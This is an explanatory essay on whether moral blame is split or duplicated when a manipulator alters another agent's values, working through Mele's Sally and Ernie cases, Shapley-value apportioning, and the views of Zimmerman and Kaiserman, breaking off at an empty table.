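# Is blame divided or duplicated when one agent manipulates another into wrongdoing?

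## The question and the terms it needs

Moral responsibility is the relation an agent has to an act or its results that can make it fitting to praise or blame the agent. The usual examples have one agent and one act. Responsibility is harder to assign when one agent changes another's values and the second agent does wrong because of the new values. A cult leader who teaches recruits to hate outsiders is a familiar example. A company that retrains an AI model, training it further to change its behavior, may be another. Philosophers disagree about how much blame each party deserves and about whether the two amounts are related.

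Much of the argument relies on two killers invented by Alfred Mele, a philosopher who writes about free will. Versions of the pair appear in his work from 1995 on. The second killer is called Beth in his article *Moral Responsibility: Radical Reversals and Original Designs* (2016) and Sweet Sally in his book *Manipulated Agents* (2019).

Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was younger he enjoyed torturing animals, but he sometimes felt guilty or squeamish and thought of giving it up. He freely set out to get rid of these hesitations by doing cruel things more and more often, until he had no mercy left. He stalks and kills a homeless man, Don.

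Sally is one of the kindest people on Earth, and her character makes her unable to do anyone serious harm on purpose. One night, while she sleeps, a team of psychologists replaces the values that prevent this with Chuck's. They leave her memory alone, so when she wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George, the desire surprises her. She thinks it over, finds that it fits everything she now cares about, and sees no good reason not to act on it if she can get away with it. She makes a plan and kills George that afternoon. In the 2016 version, the psychologists undo the changes that night, and Sally wakes up as kind as before.

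Mele gives the psychologists no motive there. Suppose they wanted George dead and picked Sally because she lived nearby. How much blame does Sally deserve for his death, and how much do the psychologists deserve? And does answering one question settle the other, so that any blame the psychologists deserve is subtracted from Sally's?

Mele holds Chuck responsible for killing Don but "cannot help but see" the altered woman as not responsible for killing George. He judges the reverse case the same way. If the psychologists give Chuck kind values for a day, and he spends it building houses for charity and buying cookies for a homeless shelter, Mele gives him no credit. Christian Helmut Wenzel, who reviewed *Manipulated Agents*, shares these verdicts. Harry Frankfurt, whom Mele quotes at length, rejected them. He held that how a person came by a desire makes no difference, provided that she is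 wholeheartedly behind it and it fits the rest of her mind. Even if a manipulator gives her a whole new character, she is responsible for what she does with it. *Quality of will and radical value reversals*, a commentary on Mele's book, takes a middle position, that a reversal like Sally's might lessen her blame and that the feeling that it removes her blame entirely should be explained away.

Some readers worry instead that the woman who kills George is no longer Sally. Mele thinks she is the same person, and her intact memory supports his view. If she were someone new, the question about Sally would no longer arise, but the question about the newcomer and the psychologists would be just as hard.

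### Natalie and Ernie

One trouble with the Sally story is that the psychologists are so obviously to blame. De Marco and Cyr note in their survey *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (2024) that people who blame the manipulator may wrongly infer that the victim is blameless. Readers may feel sure that Sally is innocent only because they are angry with the psychologists.

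The case of Natalie involves no manipulator. Natalie is as sweet as Sally was until, one night, a strange electromagnetic storm passes over her house and changes her much as the psychologists changed Sally. She wakes, deliberates as Sally did and kills her neighbour. Many people think that she, too, is not responsible, and they cannot be reacting to a manipulator. The storm is fanciful, but Mele points to a medical case that Burns and Swerdlow reported in 2003, in which a brain tumour turned a man into a paedophile and the paedophilia disappeared after surgeons removed the tumour.

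In Ernie's case, a goddess named Diana wants a certain event to happen thirty years from now. Her universe is deterministic, which means that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. Because she knows the laws and the present state of everything, she can work out exactly which zygote, placed in a woman named Mary, will grow into a man who brings the event about. She makes that zygote, and it grows into Ernie, who is mentally healthy and unusually self-controlled. Thirty years later he deliberates, judges a certain act to be best and does it, and the event follows. Mele doesn't specify the act, but for questions about blame we can suppose it is a murder. Ernie has a double, Bernie, who lives exactly the same life but whose zygote came about in the ordinary way.

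In *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, De Marco and Cyr (2024) report that many people will find Ernie not responsible, or at least less responsible than Bernie. Mele is agnostic about whether anyone can be responsible in a deterministic universe, and according to Wenzel he would welcome an argument that Ernie is responsible for some of what he does.

If we explain Sally's innocence by the overnight loss of her values, the explanation also covers Natalie, who lost her old values without a manipulator, but not Ernie, who had a designer and never lost any values. If we explain it by another agent's control, the explanation covers Ernie but not Natalie. Theories that try to do better need more discussion than a first look at the cases allows.

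Mele varies Ernie's story by stipulating that Diana is "stark raving mad" and has no grasp of morality, so she is not responsible for anything. Her plan and her power over Ernie's life are unchanged. This matters for dividing blame because, if Ernie still seems to have an excuse, it cannot rest on Diana's guilt.

### What manipulation means here

People use the word "manipulation" loosely. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to do something she does not plan to do. He might charm her, nag her, make her feel guilty, or make her doubt her own judgement until she relies on his. The psychologists do something much more drastic, which the encyclopedia calls global manipulation: the radical programming or reprogramming of all or most of an agent's mental states, by surgery, indoctrination or magic. Few people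 have explored how the two kinds connect, so we can't assume that a verdict about Sally also applies to someone who gave in to a guilt trip.

The question about blame turns mainly on a change in values. For Mele, a person values a thing when she has some positive motivation towards it and believes that it is good. An implanted craving for salt would change only what a person wants. The psychologists changed both what Sally wants and what she thinks good, which is why her new self approves of the murder when she reflects on it. A manipulator is a party who changes another agent's values or motives in order to affect what that agent does, and the altered agent is the one who acts on the changed values or motives. Natalie is an altered agent without a manipulator. Ernie does not fit these terms well, because Diana gave him his values from the start and so altered nothing, but he is useful as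 a limiting case.

A threat can work without changing its victim's values. When a robber points a gun at a bank clerk, she hands over the money because she wants to live, as she did that morning. Deception can also leave values unchanged. If a poisoner swaps the labels on two bottles and a nurse gives the patient the wrong one, the nurse kills the patient while acting from the same care she always had. Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, distinguishes manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion. Persuasion can change what a person values, but it does so through her own judgement, and she can reject the argument.

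The contrast shows why Sally's case is puzzling. The clerk can plead that she had no reasonable alternative, and the nurse that she did not know. Sally can plead neither, because nobody threatened her and she knew exactly what she was doing and to whom. If she has an excuse, it has to come from a less familiar source, such as how she got her values or who was steering her.

### Responsibility, blame and liability

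The word "responsible" has several meanings, and confusing them can easily muddle the disagreement over Sally. That disagreement is not about duty, the sense in which a babysitter is responsible for the children, or causation, the sense in which a faulty wire is responsible for a fire.

Responsibility for an outcome is the relation between an agent and an event that can make praise or blame for the event fitting. A man who turns on his bath taps, goes out for the evening and brings down the ceiling of the flat below is responsible for the damage because he controlled the taps, the water caused the damage, and he could have foreseen it. If any one of these conditions were missing, he would be less responsible or not responsible at all. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, a person flips a switch and sets off an explosion that he had no reason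 to expect. It is doubtful that he is morally responsible for the explosion, and even more doubtful that anyone should blame him. Under Carolina Sartorio's principle, which the same entry gives, an agent who is responsible for one thing is also responsible for what it causes, provided the agent met the conditions on knowledge. Responsibility for an outcome comes in degrees because control, causal contribution and foresight do.

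Blameworthiness is how much blame an agent deserves. It depends on the agent's duties and intentions as well as on responsibility for the outcome. A driver who swerves into a parked car to avoid a child is responsible for the dent, because he chose to swerve and knew what he would hit, but he deserves no blame for it. Someone who rams the same car out of spite may be just as responsible for the damage, but deserves a lot of blame.

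Liability is what an agent may have to pay or suffer because of an outcome. The driver who saved the child may still owe the car's owner for the repair, and parents pay for windows that their children break. The car's owner can claim the cost of only one repair, so if two drivers damaged the car, whatever one pays reduces what the other owes. Compensation therefore has a fixed total, but it does not follow that blame does.

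Mele's verdict on Sally covers blame as well as responsibility, because he holds that an agent who is morally responsible for a bad act of this sort deserves some moral blame for it. The verdict does not cover liability, because George would presumably have been entitled to fight Sally off, by force if he had to, whether or not she deserved blame for attacking him.

People often say "fully responsible" when they mean "solely responsible". An agent is solely responsible if they are responsible and nobody else is. An agent is fully responsible, as De Marco and Cyr use the phrase, if they have the level of responsibility that a typical responsible agent has, which need not be the highest level imaginable. For a wrong, that is the level of a typical wrongdoer without an excuse. A ten-year-old who burns down a shed on his own is solely responsible for the fire but, because of his age, probably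 not fully responsible. Two adults who plan the same fire and light it together are each, to most people's minds, about as responsible as a lone adult arsonist, though neither is solely responsible. Someone who thinks that blame comes in a fixed amount has to deny that each of the two is about as responsible as a lone arsonist.

### Three views, and the arithmetic behind them

There are three main answers to the question about Sally and the psychologists:

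- The divided view: each wrong carries a fixed total of blame, so more for one party means less for another.
- The duplicated view, of which Michael Zimmerman defended a version in 1985: one party's degree of blame does not depend on anyone else's, so two parties can each be fully to blame.
- The excuse view: the altered agent has little or no blame, because of how it came by its values or because of who controlled it.

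The difference between the divided and the duplicated view is easiest to see in numbers. Let *s* be Sally's blame for George's death and *p* the psychologists' blame, counting the team as one party. On the divided view these are shares, neither of them negative, and

*s* + *p* = 1.

The shares of blame for a wrong sum to 1, however many parties there are, and 1 stands for all the blame for that wrong. If the psychologists have 0.8, Sally has 0.2, and raising their share to 0.9 halves hers. A murder can involve more blame than a theft, so a small share of the blame for a murder may be greater than all the blame for a theft.

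On the duplicated view, *s* and *p* are degrees of blame from 0 to 1, where 1 is the blame of a typical wrongdoer with no excuse, such as Chuck. Neither value limits the other, so Sally and the psychologists can both be at 1. Their sum doesn't measure anyone's blame, just as the sum of two people's heights isn't anyone's height. The same number therefore means different things on the two views. If Sally is at 0.5, she has half of the total blame on the divided view, but on the duplicated view she is half as blameworthy as Chuck.

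The excuse view puts *s* at or near 0 but doesn't by itself determine *p*. Combined with the divided view, it puts *p* at or near 1. Combined with the duplicated view, it still leaves *p* open, and the psychologists might even have an excuse of their own.

Suppose that a sane Diana would have 0.7 of the blame for the murder Ernie commits. On the divided view, that leaves 0.3 for Ernie. If Diana is mad and everything else is the same, her share drops to 0. Ernie's share then rises from 0.3 to 1, if anyone is still to blame, although nothing in his mind, upbringing or act has changed. On the duplicated view, his blame stays the same.

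Natalie's case raises the same problem for the divided view. A storm cannot take a share of blame, so if Natalie has any blame she has all of it, while Sally, with much the same mind and the same kind of act, has only 0.2. A defender of the divided view could reply that nobody is to blame for what Natalie did, and that her neighbour's death was a misfortune like death by lightning. But the defender would then have to explain why Sally has even 0.2.

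## Blame as a fixed total to be divided

Despite the problem with Natalie's case, the divided view is close to the way people talk. They speak of sharing the blame for a failed project, shifting it onto a colleague, or accepting half of it. When they call one country "wholly responsible" for a war, listeners take this to clear the other countries. Some therapists reason in the same way. In a common exercise in cognitive behavioural therapy, a patient who feels crushing guilt about a past event divides a circle into slices for everyone who had a part in it. The others' slices leave less of the circle for the patient, who may come to see that they were less at fault than they thought.

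Talk of sharing blame is weak evidence on its own that blame is divided, since two people who share a secret each know all of it. Talk of shifting blame is harder to reconcile with duplication, because whatever shifts onto one person has to leave another.

Frances Kamm, a moral philosopher, argues that responsibility does shift. In a case from Bernard Williams, a captain is about to shoot twenty villagers but offers to free nineteen if a visitor, Jim, shoots one himself. Kamm holds that if Jim accepts, responsibility for the death "gets shifted" to the captain, because the initiative for the killing came from the captain's offer. She contrasts this with a case where the captain makes no offer. Jim, watching from a distance with a mind-reading device, learns that the captain would free nineteen villagers if someone else killed one first, and shoots one. In this case, she thinks some of the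 responsibility stays with Jim.

Jim kills one person to save the same nineteen in both cases, so the good he does can't explain why he would be less responsible in one of them. But the cases also differ in what Jim does, because he takes the initiative himself in the one with the mind-reading device. Someone who thinks that Jim's responsibility depends only on facts about Jim could therefore accept both of Kamm's verdicts and deny that any responsibility passes from him to the captain.

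Another difference is that Jim keeps his own values and kills reluctantly, whereas Sally wants George dead. Still, if the psychologists changed her in order to get George killed, they initiated the killing as clearly as the captain did in Jim's case. Kamm's reason for moving responsibility from Jim to the captain would then seem to justify moving some of Sally's to the psychologists.

Another argument for a fixed total is that blame would otherwise multiply with every helper. Indiana University's *Who Is Responsible* uses Shirley Jackson's story about a village of some 300 people who stone a neighbor to death. If the villagers share the blame equally, each has 1/300 of it. If each is fully to blame, one death produces as much blame as 300 murders, assuming blame can be added up at all. The result is starker if a million people knowingly kill a man by each dropping a grain of sand into a pit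 he has fallen into. If each is fully to blame, all million are guilty of murder, which many people will find hard to accept.

The sand example is also a problem for equal shares, because a man who wants to kill his rival could reduce his own blame to about a millionth by recruiting a million helpers. Indiana University's text gives up proportional shares for this reason. Both sides have an awkward result to explain, so one side's difficulty doesn't show that the other is right.

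People also want a measure that shows who deserves more blame. Degrees from 0 to 1 allow that comparison without a fixed total, but a fixed total also shows how much blame is left for everybody else. If a judge gives the psychologists 80 per cent of the blame, the others involved have 20 per cent between them. If she says only that the psychologists are 0.8 as blameworthy as a typical murderer, we can't infer how blameworthy Sally is.

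### Who defends a fixed total

Outright defenders of the view that blame is a fixed total are hard to find, and critics who complain of a "pie fallacy" mostly accuse people of presupposing it. Blomberg and Hindriks, in *Collective Responsibility and Acting Together*, give L. Jonathan Cohen's 1981 essay on famine as an example. According to Pomona College's *Shared Responsibility* (2021), a student guide to the essay, Cohen argued that people who have given their fair share to famine relief are not responsible for deaths that occur because others gave nothing, and that it is those others who let the victims die.

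Cohen divides a task that has a natural total, the number of people who need food, but it doesn't follow that blame for failing at the task has a total too. Cohen also admits exceptions. Suppose two children are drowning, there is a rescuer for each, and one rescuer runs away. Cohen agrees that the other can't simply refuse to save the second child. If she does refuse, presumably both adults are to blame for that child's death, and the guilt of the one who ran away doesn't remove hers.

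Elazar Weinryb wrote in 1980 that our idea of responsibility "requires that it should be uniquely ascribed", meaning that only one agent can be responsible for a given thing. If blame is a fixed total, one party would always get all of it and everyone else none. We would have to hold either Sally or the psychologists responsible, but not both. Blomberg and Hindriks reply that several people can clearly bring about one event and each be to blame for it.

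Some philosophers have discussed a weaker idea, that each person's blame decreases as more people become involved, whether or not the shares sum to a constant. For instance, two killers might each bear 0.8 of the blame that a lone killer would. Gregory Mellema criticized the idea in *Shared responsibility and ethical dilutionism* (1985). In his book *Individuals, Groups, and Shared Moral Responsibility* (1988), he tried to separate the factors that affect each sharer's responsibility from those that people wrongly think affect it. Larry May defends a kind of dilution for cases in which a group of people fail to act, because people are less inclined to help when others are present. On this account, the presence of others reduces someone's blame only through its effect on her mind, so his argument doesn't support the view that blame has a fixed total.

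Derek Parfit rejected a view related to the divided view, which he called the share-of-the-total view. It holds that when people produce a benefit together, each counts as having produced an equal share of it. Suppose four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save a hundred miners from a flooded shaft. Three are already there. You could be the fourth, or go elsewhere and save ten other people on your own. If you went elsewhere, somebody else would take your place on the platform. Your share if you join is 25 lives, which is more than ten, so the view implies that you should join. But then the ten die, and the miners would have lived anyway. Parfit's example doesn't refute the divided view, because he was criticizing a way of deciding what to do, whereas blame concerns what people have already done. It does show that someone's share of a result can differ greatly from the difference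 she made to it.

A view can also resemble the divided view without assuming a fixed total. Bernstein, in *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, proposes that an agent's responsibility for an outcome is proportionate to her causal contribution. Suppose that two assassins, unaware of each other, shoot the same man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. If each assassin caused the death in full, each is as responsible as a lone assassin would be. If each contributed less, because the man would have died even without that assassin's shot, each is less responsible. Bernstein doesn't choose between these answers, but she reports that when a hundred assassins each press a button that would have sufficed, many people feel that the number of assassins lessens each one's responsibility. That feeling is probably the best intuitive support for dilution, although it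 leaves open whether the shares sum to a fixed total.

### The Shapley value

The computer scientists Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) give the most exact way of dividing blame in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*. They begin with the blame of a group, because they think that starting with individuals can make blame disappear. In their example, a hundred fishermen live by a lake whose fish will die out if ten or more of them overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, concludes that his own catch will make no difference, and overfishes too. If blame depends on how much difference a person expected to make, each fisherman's blame is close to 0, even though the group is clearly to blame.

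A group's blame, in their definition, depends on what its members could have done by coordinating. Suppose that some plan would have lowered the probability of the bad outcome by δ, at an extra cost of *c*. The group's blame relative to that plan is

δ × (*N* − *c*) / *N*,

where *N* is a number larger than any of the costs, and a larger *N* makes costs matter less. The group's degree of blame is the highest score that any plan open to it yields. Fishermen who had no common language, and so could hardly have coordinated, score close to 0. If they could easily have agreed to fine anyone who overfished, they score much higher.

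Friedenberg and Halpern then divide the group's blame among its members under three conditions:

- Efficiency: the members' shares sum to the blame of the whole group.
- Symmetry: renaming the members changes nobody's share.
- Strong monotonicity: if a member adds at least as much to the blame of every group in one situation as in another, her share is at least as large in the first situation.

Only one rule meets all three conditions. It is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation, and which others have since used to divide shared costs. Imagine the parties joining a group one at a time. Give each newcomer the amount by which the group's blame rises when she joins. Do this for every possible order of joining, and average the results. If *v*(*S*) is the blame of a group *S*, *n* the number of parties and *k* the number in *S*, then

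share of *j* = Σ [(*k* − 1)! (*n* − *k*)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S*) − *v*(*S* without *j*)],

where the sum runs over every group *S* that includes *j*. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which the other members of *S* arrive before *j* and everyone else arrives after. The second is what *j* adds on arrival.

The shares must sum to the group's total. In any one order, the blame starts at 0 when nobody has joined and ends at the total when everybody has, so the increases add up to the total. Averaging over the orders doesn't change that sum.

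Friedenberg and Halpern adopt Efficiency, the rule that individual shares add up to the group's blame, because they set out to apportion that blame. The rule therefore can't show that blame itself has a total. They note that David Cooper, a philosopher who wrote on collective responsibility in 1968, would probably reject it. Cooper compared a group to a stew, whose flavour comes from the combination and can't be divided into measurable parts belonging to each ingredient. They also say that their definition fits at most one of the ways people use the word "blame". An earlier measure that Halpern devised with Hana Chockler doesn't require the shares to add up to a fixed total.

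### Sally and a spare manipulator

The rule can be applied to Sally's case by scoring a group 1 if its members could have prevented George's death and 0 if they couldn't, ignoring costs for now. The psychologists count as one manipulator, who could have prevented the death by leaving Sally alone. Sally could have prevented it by not killing him. Whoever joins first therefore raises the score from 0 to 1, and whoever joins second adds nothing. Each party comes first in one of the two possible orders, so each gets 1/2.

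In a variant of the case, a second manipulator would have altered Sally in the same way if the first had not. Neither manipulator could have saved George alone, but the two together could have, and Sally could still have saved him by herself. The three agents can join in six different orders.

| Order of joining | Who raises the score to 1 |
|---|---|
| Sally, manipulator A, manipulator B | Sally |
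| Sally, manipulator B, manipulator A | Sally |
| manipulator A, Sally, manipulator B | Sally |
| manipulator B, Sally, manipulator A | Sally |
| manipulator A, manipulator B, Sally | manipulator B |
| manipulator B, manipulator A, Sally | manipulator A |

Sally gets 2/3 of the blame, and each of the two manipulators gets 1/6. With nine manipulators, any one of whom would have been enough, Sally gets 9/10 and each manipulator gets 1/90.

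This looks wrong. Sally's mind, plan and murder are the same in both cases, yet her blame rises because someone she has never heard of was waiting in reserve. The manipulators can also reduce their own blame by hiring substitutes.

A defender could say that the shares reflect who could have stopped the killing. With one manipulator, either the manipulator or Sally could have stopped it alone, but with two, only Sally could. People expect more of someone who is the last safeguard. A lifeguard who wanders off when he is the only one on duty seems worse than one who leaves three colleagues watching the water.

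The lifeguard, however, knows that he is the only one, and Sally knows nothing about the manipulators. This suggests a better reply, which Friedenberg and Halpern's definition allows. Their scores are relative to a set of beliefs, and we can use the beliefs of the person whose blame is in question. A spare manipulator Sally doesn't know about then makes no difference to her blame.

If we accept this reply, blame no longer has a fixed total. Sally doesn't know about the first manipulator either, so by her own beliefs nobody else had any part in the killing, and her blame is 1. By the manipulator's beliefs, the manipulator's blame is 1/2, which brings the sum to 1½. Efficiency guarantees the fixed total only when we use one set of beliefs for everyone. Friedenberg and Halpern suggest using the beliefs that society thinks reasonable, which would restore the total. But if those beliefs include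 the spare manipulator, Sally's share rises again because of something she didn't know about.

Sally's share also depends on how we count the parties. Suppose that the change in her needed five psychologists, any of whom could have prevented it by refusing. If the team counts as one party, her share is 1/2. If we count the psychologists separately, six parties could each have saved George, and her share is 1/6. Adding manipulators therefore lowers her share if they are necessary and raises it if they are superfluous. The share of the man with a million helpers varies in the same way. If he is indispensable and any one helper would be enough, his share is almost 1. If he needs every helper, his share is about a millionth, and the objection to equal shares applies again.

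### Natalie and a smaller total

Friedenberg and Halpern do not fix the total at 1, which gives a defender of the divided view a possible reply about Natalie. In their main example, a committee of seven votes on a bill that needs four votes to pass. All seven think it would be better for the bill to pass, but five vote against it, and it fails. The committee's total blame depends on whose beliefs we use. One member who voted against the bill thought that each of the others had a 60 per cent chance of voting for it. The total is about 0.390 by her beliefs, and her share of it is 0.073. Another member who voted against it put those chances at 40 per cent, so putting pressure on colleagues seemed more important. The total is about 0.560 by that member's beliefs, and about 0.157 by the beliefs of a member who voted in favour.

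So the total blame can be smaller when people could have done less to prevent the wrong. In Natalie's case, nobody could have stopped the storm, and with her new values she might have found it very hard to spare her neighbour. A defender of the divided view can therefore deny that she bears a murderer's full blame.

Friedenberg and Halpern count mental effort and emotional strain as costs. Suppose that in the simplified example, these costs of holding back reduce Sally's score from 1 to 0.4 when we consider her by herself. The manipulator could have left her alone at no cost, so the manipulator still scores 1, and so do the two together. Sally adds 0.4 if she joins first and nothing if she joins second, so her share is the average, 0.2. The manipulator adds 1 if first and 0.6 if second, for a share of 0.8.

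If Natalie finds it as hard to hold back as Sally does, she also scores 0.4, and as the only party she gets all of it. Natalie has less blame than a typical murderer, which is an improvement, but she still has twice as much as Sally. Sally gets half of Natalie's score whatever it is, so the two are equally to blame only if the score is 0, and then neither has any blame, as the excuse view holds.

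A defender could close the gap by assigning the storm a share. If we treat the storm as if it were a manipulator, its share is 0.8 and Natalie's is 0.2, the same as Sally's. Nobody deserves blame for the storm's share, so the blame that people deserve for the neighbour's death sums to 0.2. The same approach helps with Diana, the goddess who designed Ernie. If she is mad, her share is still 0.7, but nobody deserves blame for it, and Ernie's share remains 0.3.

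This is probably the most defensible form of the view, but it gives up much of the original. We now divide the causing of the wrong, and each agent is to blame for at most her own part. In the notation for Sally and the psychologists, *s* + *p* ≤ 1 replaces *s* + *p* = 1. Sally's blame no longer depends on whether the psychologists are guilty or mad, only on how much they contributed. The fixed total is now only a maximum, so two people can't both have a blame of 1 for the same wrong.

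A defender of the fixed total also has to say which causes get a share. George would have lived if he had been away that afternoon, and if every condition of that kind gets a share, Sally's shrinks to almost nothing. In practice people separate causes from background conditions by picking out whatever was abnormal, or at least they tend to. They blame a forest fire on the lightning and ignore the oxygen in the air. A storm that rewrites someone's values is certainly abnormal. A brutal childhood is a less clear case, and if it gets a share too, many ordinary murderers bear only part of the blame.

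## Zimmerman's case that each can be fully responsible

Even the weakened divided view limits the total blame for a wrong. The moral philosopher Michael Zimmerman rejected any such limit in two 1985 papers. *Sharing Responsibility* deals with several people who bring about one outcome. *Intervening Agents and Moral Responsibility* deals with people whose acts lead to harm through another person's later act.

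Zimmerman thought Weinryb was plainly wrong to allow only one responsible agent, but he was more interested in a mistake that even people who disagree with Weinryb can make. They talk about sharing responsibility as if "there is just so much responsibility to go around", so that each person has less of it when more people are responsible. Zimmerman denied that anyone's responsibility ever shrinks in this way.

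Zimmerman claims only that nobody is less responsible simply because others are responsible too. Other people's actions can still affect how responsible someone is. If a colleague lies to you about what a switch does, and you press it and flood the building, you are less responsible for the flood than if you had known. But that is because you were ignorant, and a misprinted label would have excused you just as much.

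Critics now call this mistake the pie fallacy. In *Responsibility Pie Fallacy*, a teaching page of a few lines, Lee (2010) rejects the idea of a fixed total of responsibility without giving an argument. The philosopher Alex Kaiserman, who shares Zimmerman's conclusion, argues against it from a principle he calls Individualism, which holds that an agent's degree of responsibility for an outcome depends only on facts about the agent, the outcome and the relations between them.

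Other people may have caused those facts. In an example of Kaiserman's, someone slips a man a drug that makes him uncontrollably violent, and he hurts a bystander. The man isn't responsible, because he had no control over what he did. Whoever drugged him took that control away, but we can explain completely why he isn't responsible without mentioning that person. Similarly, a woman may be tall because of her parents' genes, but her height is still a fact about her.

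Individualism leaves open whether Sally is fully responsible for killing George, but it limits what could make her less responsible. The overnight change could reduce her responsibility by damaging her control over her actions, since that is a fact about Sally, but the psychologists' guilt could not reduce it.

Kaiserman's principle is about responsibility for outcomes and the divided view is about blame, but the conclusion carries over fairly easily. Blameworthiness also depends on an agent's duties and intentions, which have no fixed total, because one person's malice doesn't reduce anyone else's. If responsibility has no fixed total either, it is hard to see why blame would have one.

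### What makes someone more or less responsible

Kaiserman thinks that responsibility for an outcome has three dimensions, which correspond to the three conditions in the bath taps example. One of these, the agential dimension, is the connection between the agent and her action. A kleptomaniac who compulsively steals a watch causes the owner's loss but isn't responsible for it, because he didn't act freely. In Kaiserman's view, people act freely to the extent that they respond to reasons for and against what they are doing.

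The epistemic dimension is the connection between the outcome and what the agent could have foreseen. If a woman walks her dog in the park on a bright day and lightning kills the dog, she isn't responsible for its death, although she brought it there. Kaiserman thinks it is probably enough that people knew or should have known they were running a large enough risk of that kind of outcome, even if they didn't foresee the exact one.

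The causal dimension is how much the agent's action contributed to the outcome. On Kaiserman's definition, events together cause an outcome if, in the circumstances, they were enough to bring it about and no smaller group of them was. Each event in a group like this is a cause. If the group has only one member, that event causes the outcome by itself. In a larger group, each event only contributes to causing it, and Kaiserman thinks one event can contribute more than another, just as one co-author can write more of a book than another.

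### Three shootings

He tests these ideas on cases borrowed from Bernstein. In all of them, an assassin, A, shoots a man in order to kill him, and the man dies.

- One Assassin: A is the only person who shoots, and his bullet is enough to kill.
- Two Assassins: A and B, who are unaware of each other, hit the man at the same moment. Either bullet would have killed him.
- Two Assassins (Hardy Victim): A and B again hit the man at the same moment, but he is unusually tough. He would have survived either bullet alone.

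A has the same intention, control and foresight in all three cases, so any difference in his responsibility has to come from the causal dimension. His shot was enough by itself in One Assassin, and in Two Assassins his shot and B's were each enough by themselves. The two shots together don't count as a further cause, because either one was already enough. The death therefore has two complete causes. A and B each have their own pie, as Kaiserman puts it, and each is as responsible for the death as A is in One Assassin.

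The hardy victim would have survived either shot alone, but not both. Each shot only contributed to the death, so Kaiserman concludes that A is less responsible than in One Assassin. The more B's shot contributed relative to A's, the less responsible A is.

The strength of the other cause lowers A's responsibility, whether or not anyone is to blame for that cause, so this isn't a return to the pie. Suppose B reasonably believed that his gun was loaded with blanks, so that he isn't responsible for anything. Or suppose there is no B, and a second gun goes off by accident on a shelf and hits the man at the same moment. A's shot contributes just as much in these cases as in the original, so A's responsibility is the same in all three.

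Zimmerman thinks A is fully responsible in all three cases. He holds that causation does not come in degrees and that A's shot caused the death each time. He and Kaiserman therefore disagree about the hardy victim, but they agree about Two Assassins. If their verdict on that case is right, it is enough to refute the idea of a fixed total.

A defender of the divided view has to say that each of the two assassins is half responsible. Suppose the police arrest A and establish that his bullet was fatal. A week later they find a second bullet, from a stranger's gun, which struck at the same moment and would also have been fatal. On the divided view, they should now consider A half as responsible as before. Most people would probably say instead that A is just as responsible and that the police have found a second murderer.

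Bernstein's case of a hundred assassins, each with a button, suggests that each person's blame shrinks as the number of wrongdoers grows. But anyone who trusts this intuition has to explain why a hundredth person pressing a button would reduce the blame of the other ninety-nine.

### A bomb that two people light

Unlike the two assassins, who acted side by side, the psychologists acted first, and George died because of what Sally did next. Under the autonomy doctrine of Anglo-American criminal law, as Blomberg (2023) describes it in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, if a second person freely and intentionally does something that leads to the harm, this breaks the moral connection between the harm and the first person's act. Zimmerman argued in *Intervening Agents and Moral Responsibility* that, for moral purposes, there is "nothing special about intervening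 agents".

Kaiserman uses three bombings to examine the idea. In the first, A plants a bomb outside a man's house and lights the fuse, and the explosion kills the man. In the second, the fuse goes out before it reaches the bomb, but B, another enemy of the man, happens to walk past, sees his chance and relights it. In the third, lightning relights the fuse instead.

A seems much less responsible for the death when B relights the fuse than in the plain case. But A also seems less responsible when lightning relights it, and lightning can't take over anyone's responsibility. So the first comparison doesn't show that B has taken over some of A's responsibility. The legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré likewise noted that an extraordinary natural event can relieve a wrongdoer of responsibility, as an intervening person can.

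Zimmerman tentatively explained the difference by suggesting that we often can't foresee or control what other people will do, and so can't foresee or control the results. Kaiserman, who explains it differently, replies that the death was just as foreseeable in all three cases. When A lit the fuse, he expected the bomb to go off and kill the man, and it did. He was wrong only about how the fire would reach the bomb, and that kind of ignorance doesn't excuse anyone. A murderer who thinks his gun uses gunpowder is no less responsible if it secretly fires its bullets by electricity.

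Kaiserman instead attributes the difference to causation. In the plain case, lighting the fuse was enough to kill the man. In the other two the fuse went out, so lighting it wasn't enough, and A only contributed to the death. Zimmerman can't adopt this explanation, because he denies that people can contribute to different degrees. He could still say that A deserves the same blame in all three cases, since A did everything he thought necessary to kill someone. I find this plausible about blame, but it doesn't explain why A seems less responsible for the death itself.

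The relit fuse example does little to help the psychologists. B already hated the victim, and A was lucky that B came along. The psychologists gave Sally her motive, so they did not have to wait for someone who already had it. A closer parallel would be a bomber who fills a peaceful neighbour with hatred and then leaves him beside the fuse.

### Counting the changes

The measure that Halpern devised with Hana Chockler dates from 2004. On their account, an agent's degree of responsibility for an outcome is

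1 / (*N* + 1),

where *N* is the smallest number of changes to the situation that would make the outcome depend on what the agent did. In One Assassin, the death already depends on A's shot, so *N* is 0 and his score is 1. In Two Assassins, the man would have died without A's shot. One change, taking away B's shot, would make the death depend on A's, so *N* is 1 and each assassin scores 1/2. With the hardy victim, the death depends on each shot as things stand, and both assassins score 1.

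These scores are the reverse of Kaiserman's, and he accuses Chockler and Halpern of the pie fallacy. Their main examples are votes. Someone who votes for a motion that passes 5–4 scores 1. If it passes 9–0, four others would have to change sides before her vote mattered, so she scores 1/5. Chockler and Halpern say that responsibility is more diffuse in the unanimous vote. But they admit that it may also seem more diffuse in a vote of 100–99 than in one of 1–0, although their formula gives every supporter 1 in both. Kaiserman infers that the intuition behind the formula is that more people must mean less responsibility for each.

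He may be right about the intuition, but the scores aren't shares of a fixed total. The scores of the five supporters in the 5–4 vote sum to 5, and those of the nine in the unanimous vote sum to 9/5. The formula also passes the test Kaiserman applied to his own account. If we replace B in Two Assassins with a gun that goes off by accident, A still scores 1/2. A's score falls because the death would have happened anyway, whether or not anyone else is responsible for it. That is a fact about the relation between A and the outcome, so the formula is compatible with Individualism.

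The table gives the two assassins' degrees of responsibility on four accounts. The Shapley value, which divides a group's blame by averaging what each member adds, gives each assassin 1/2 in both cases. Kaiserman's scores for the hardy victim assume that the two shots contributed equally.

| Account | Two Assassins | Two Assassins (Hardy Victim) |
|---|---|---|
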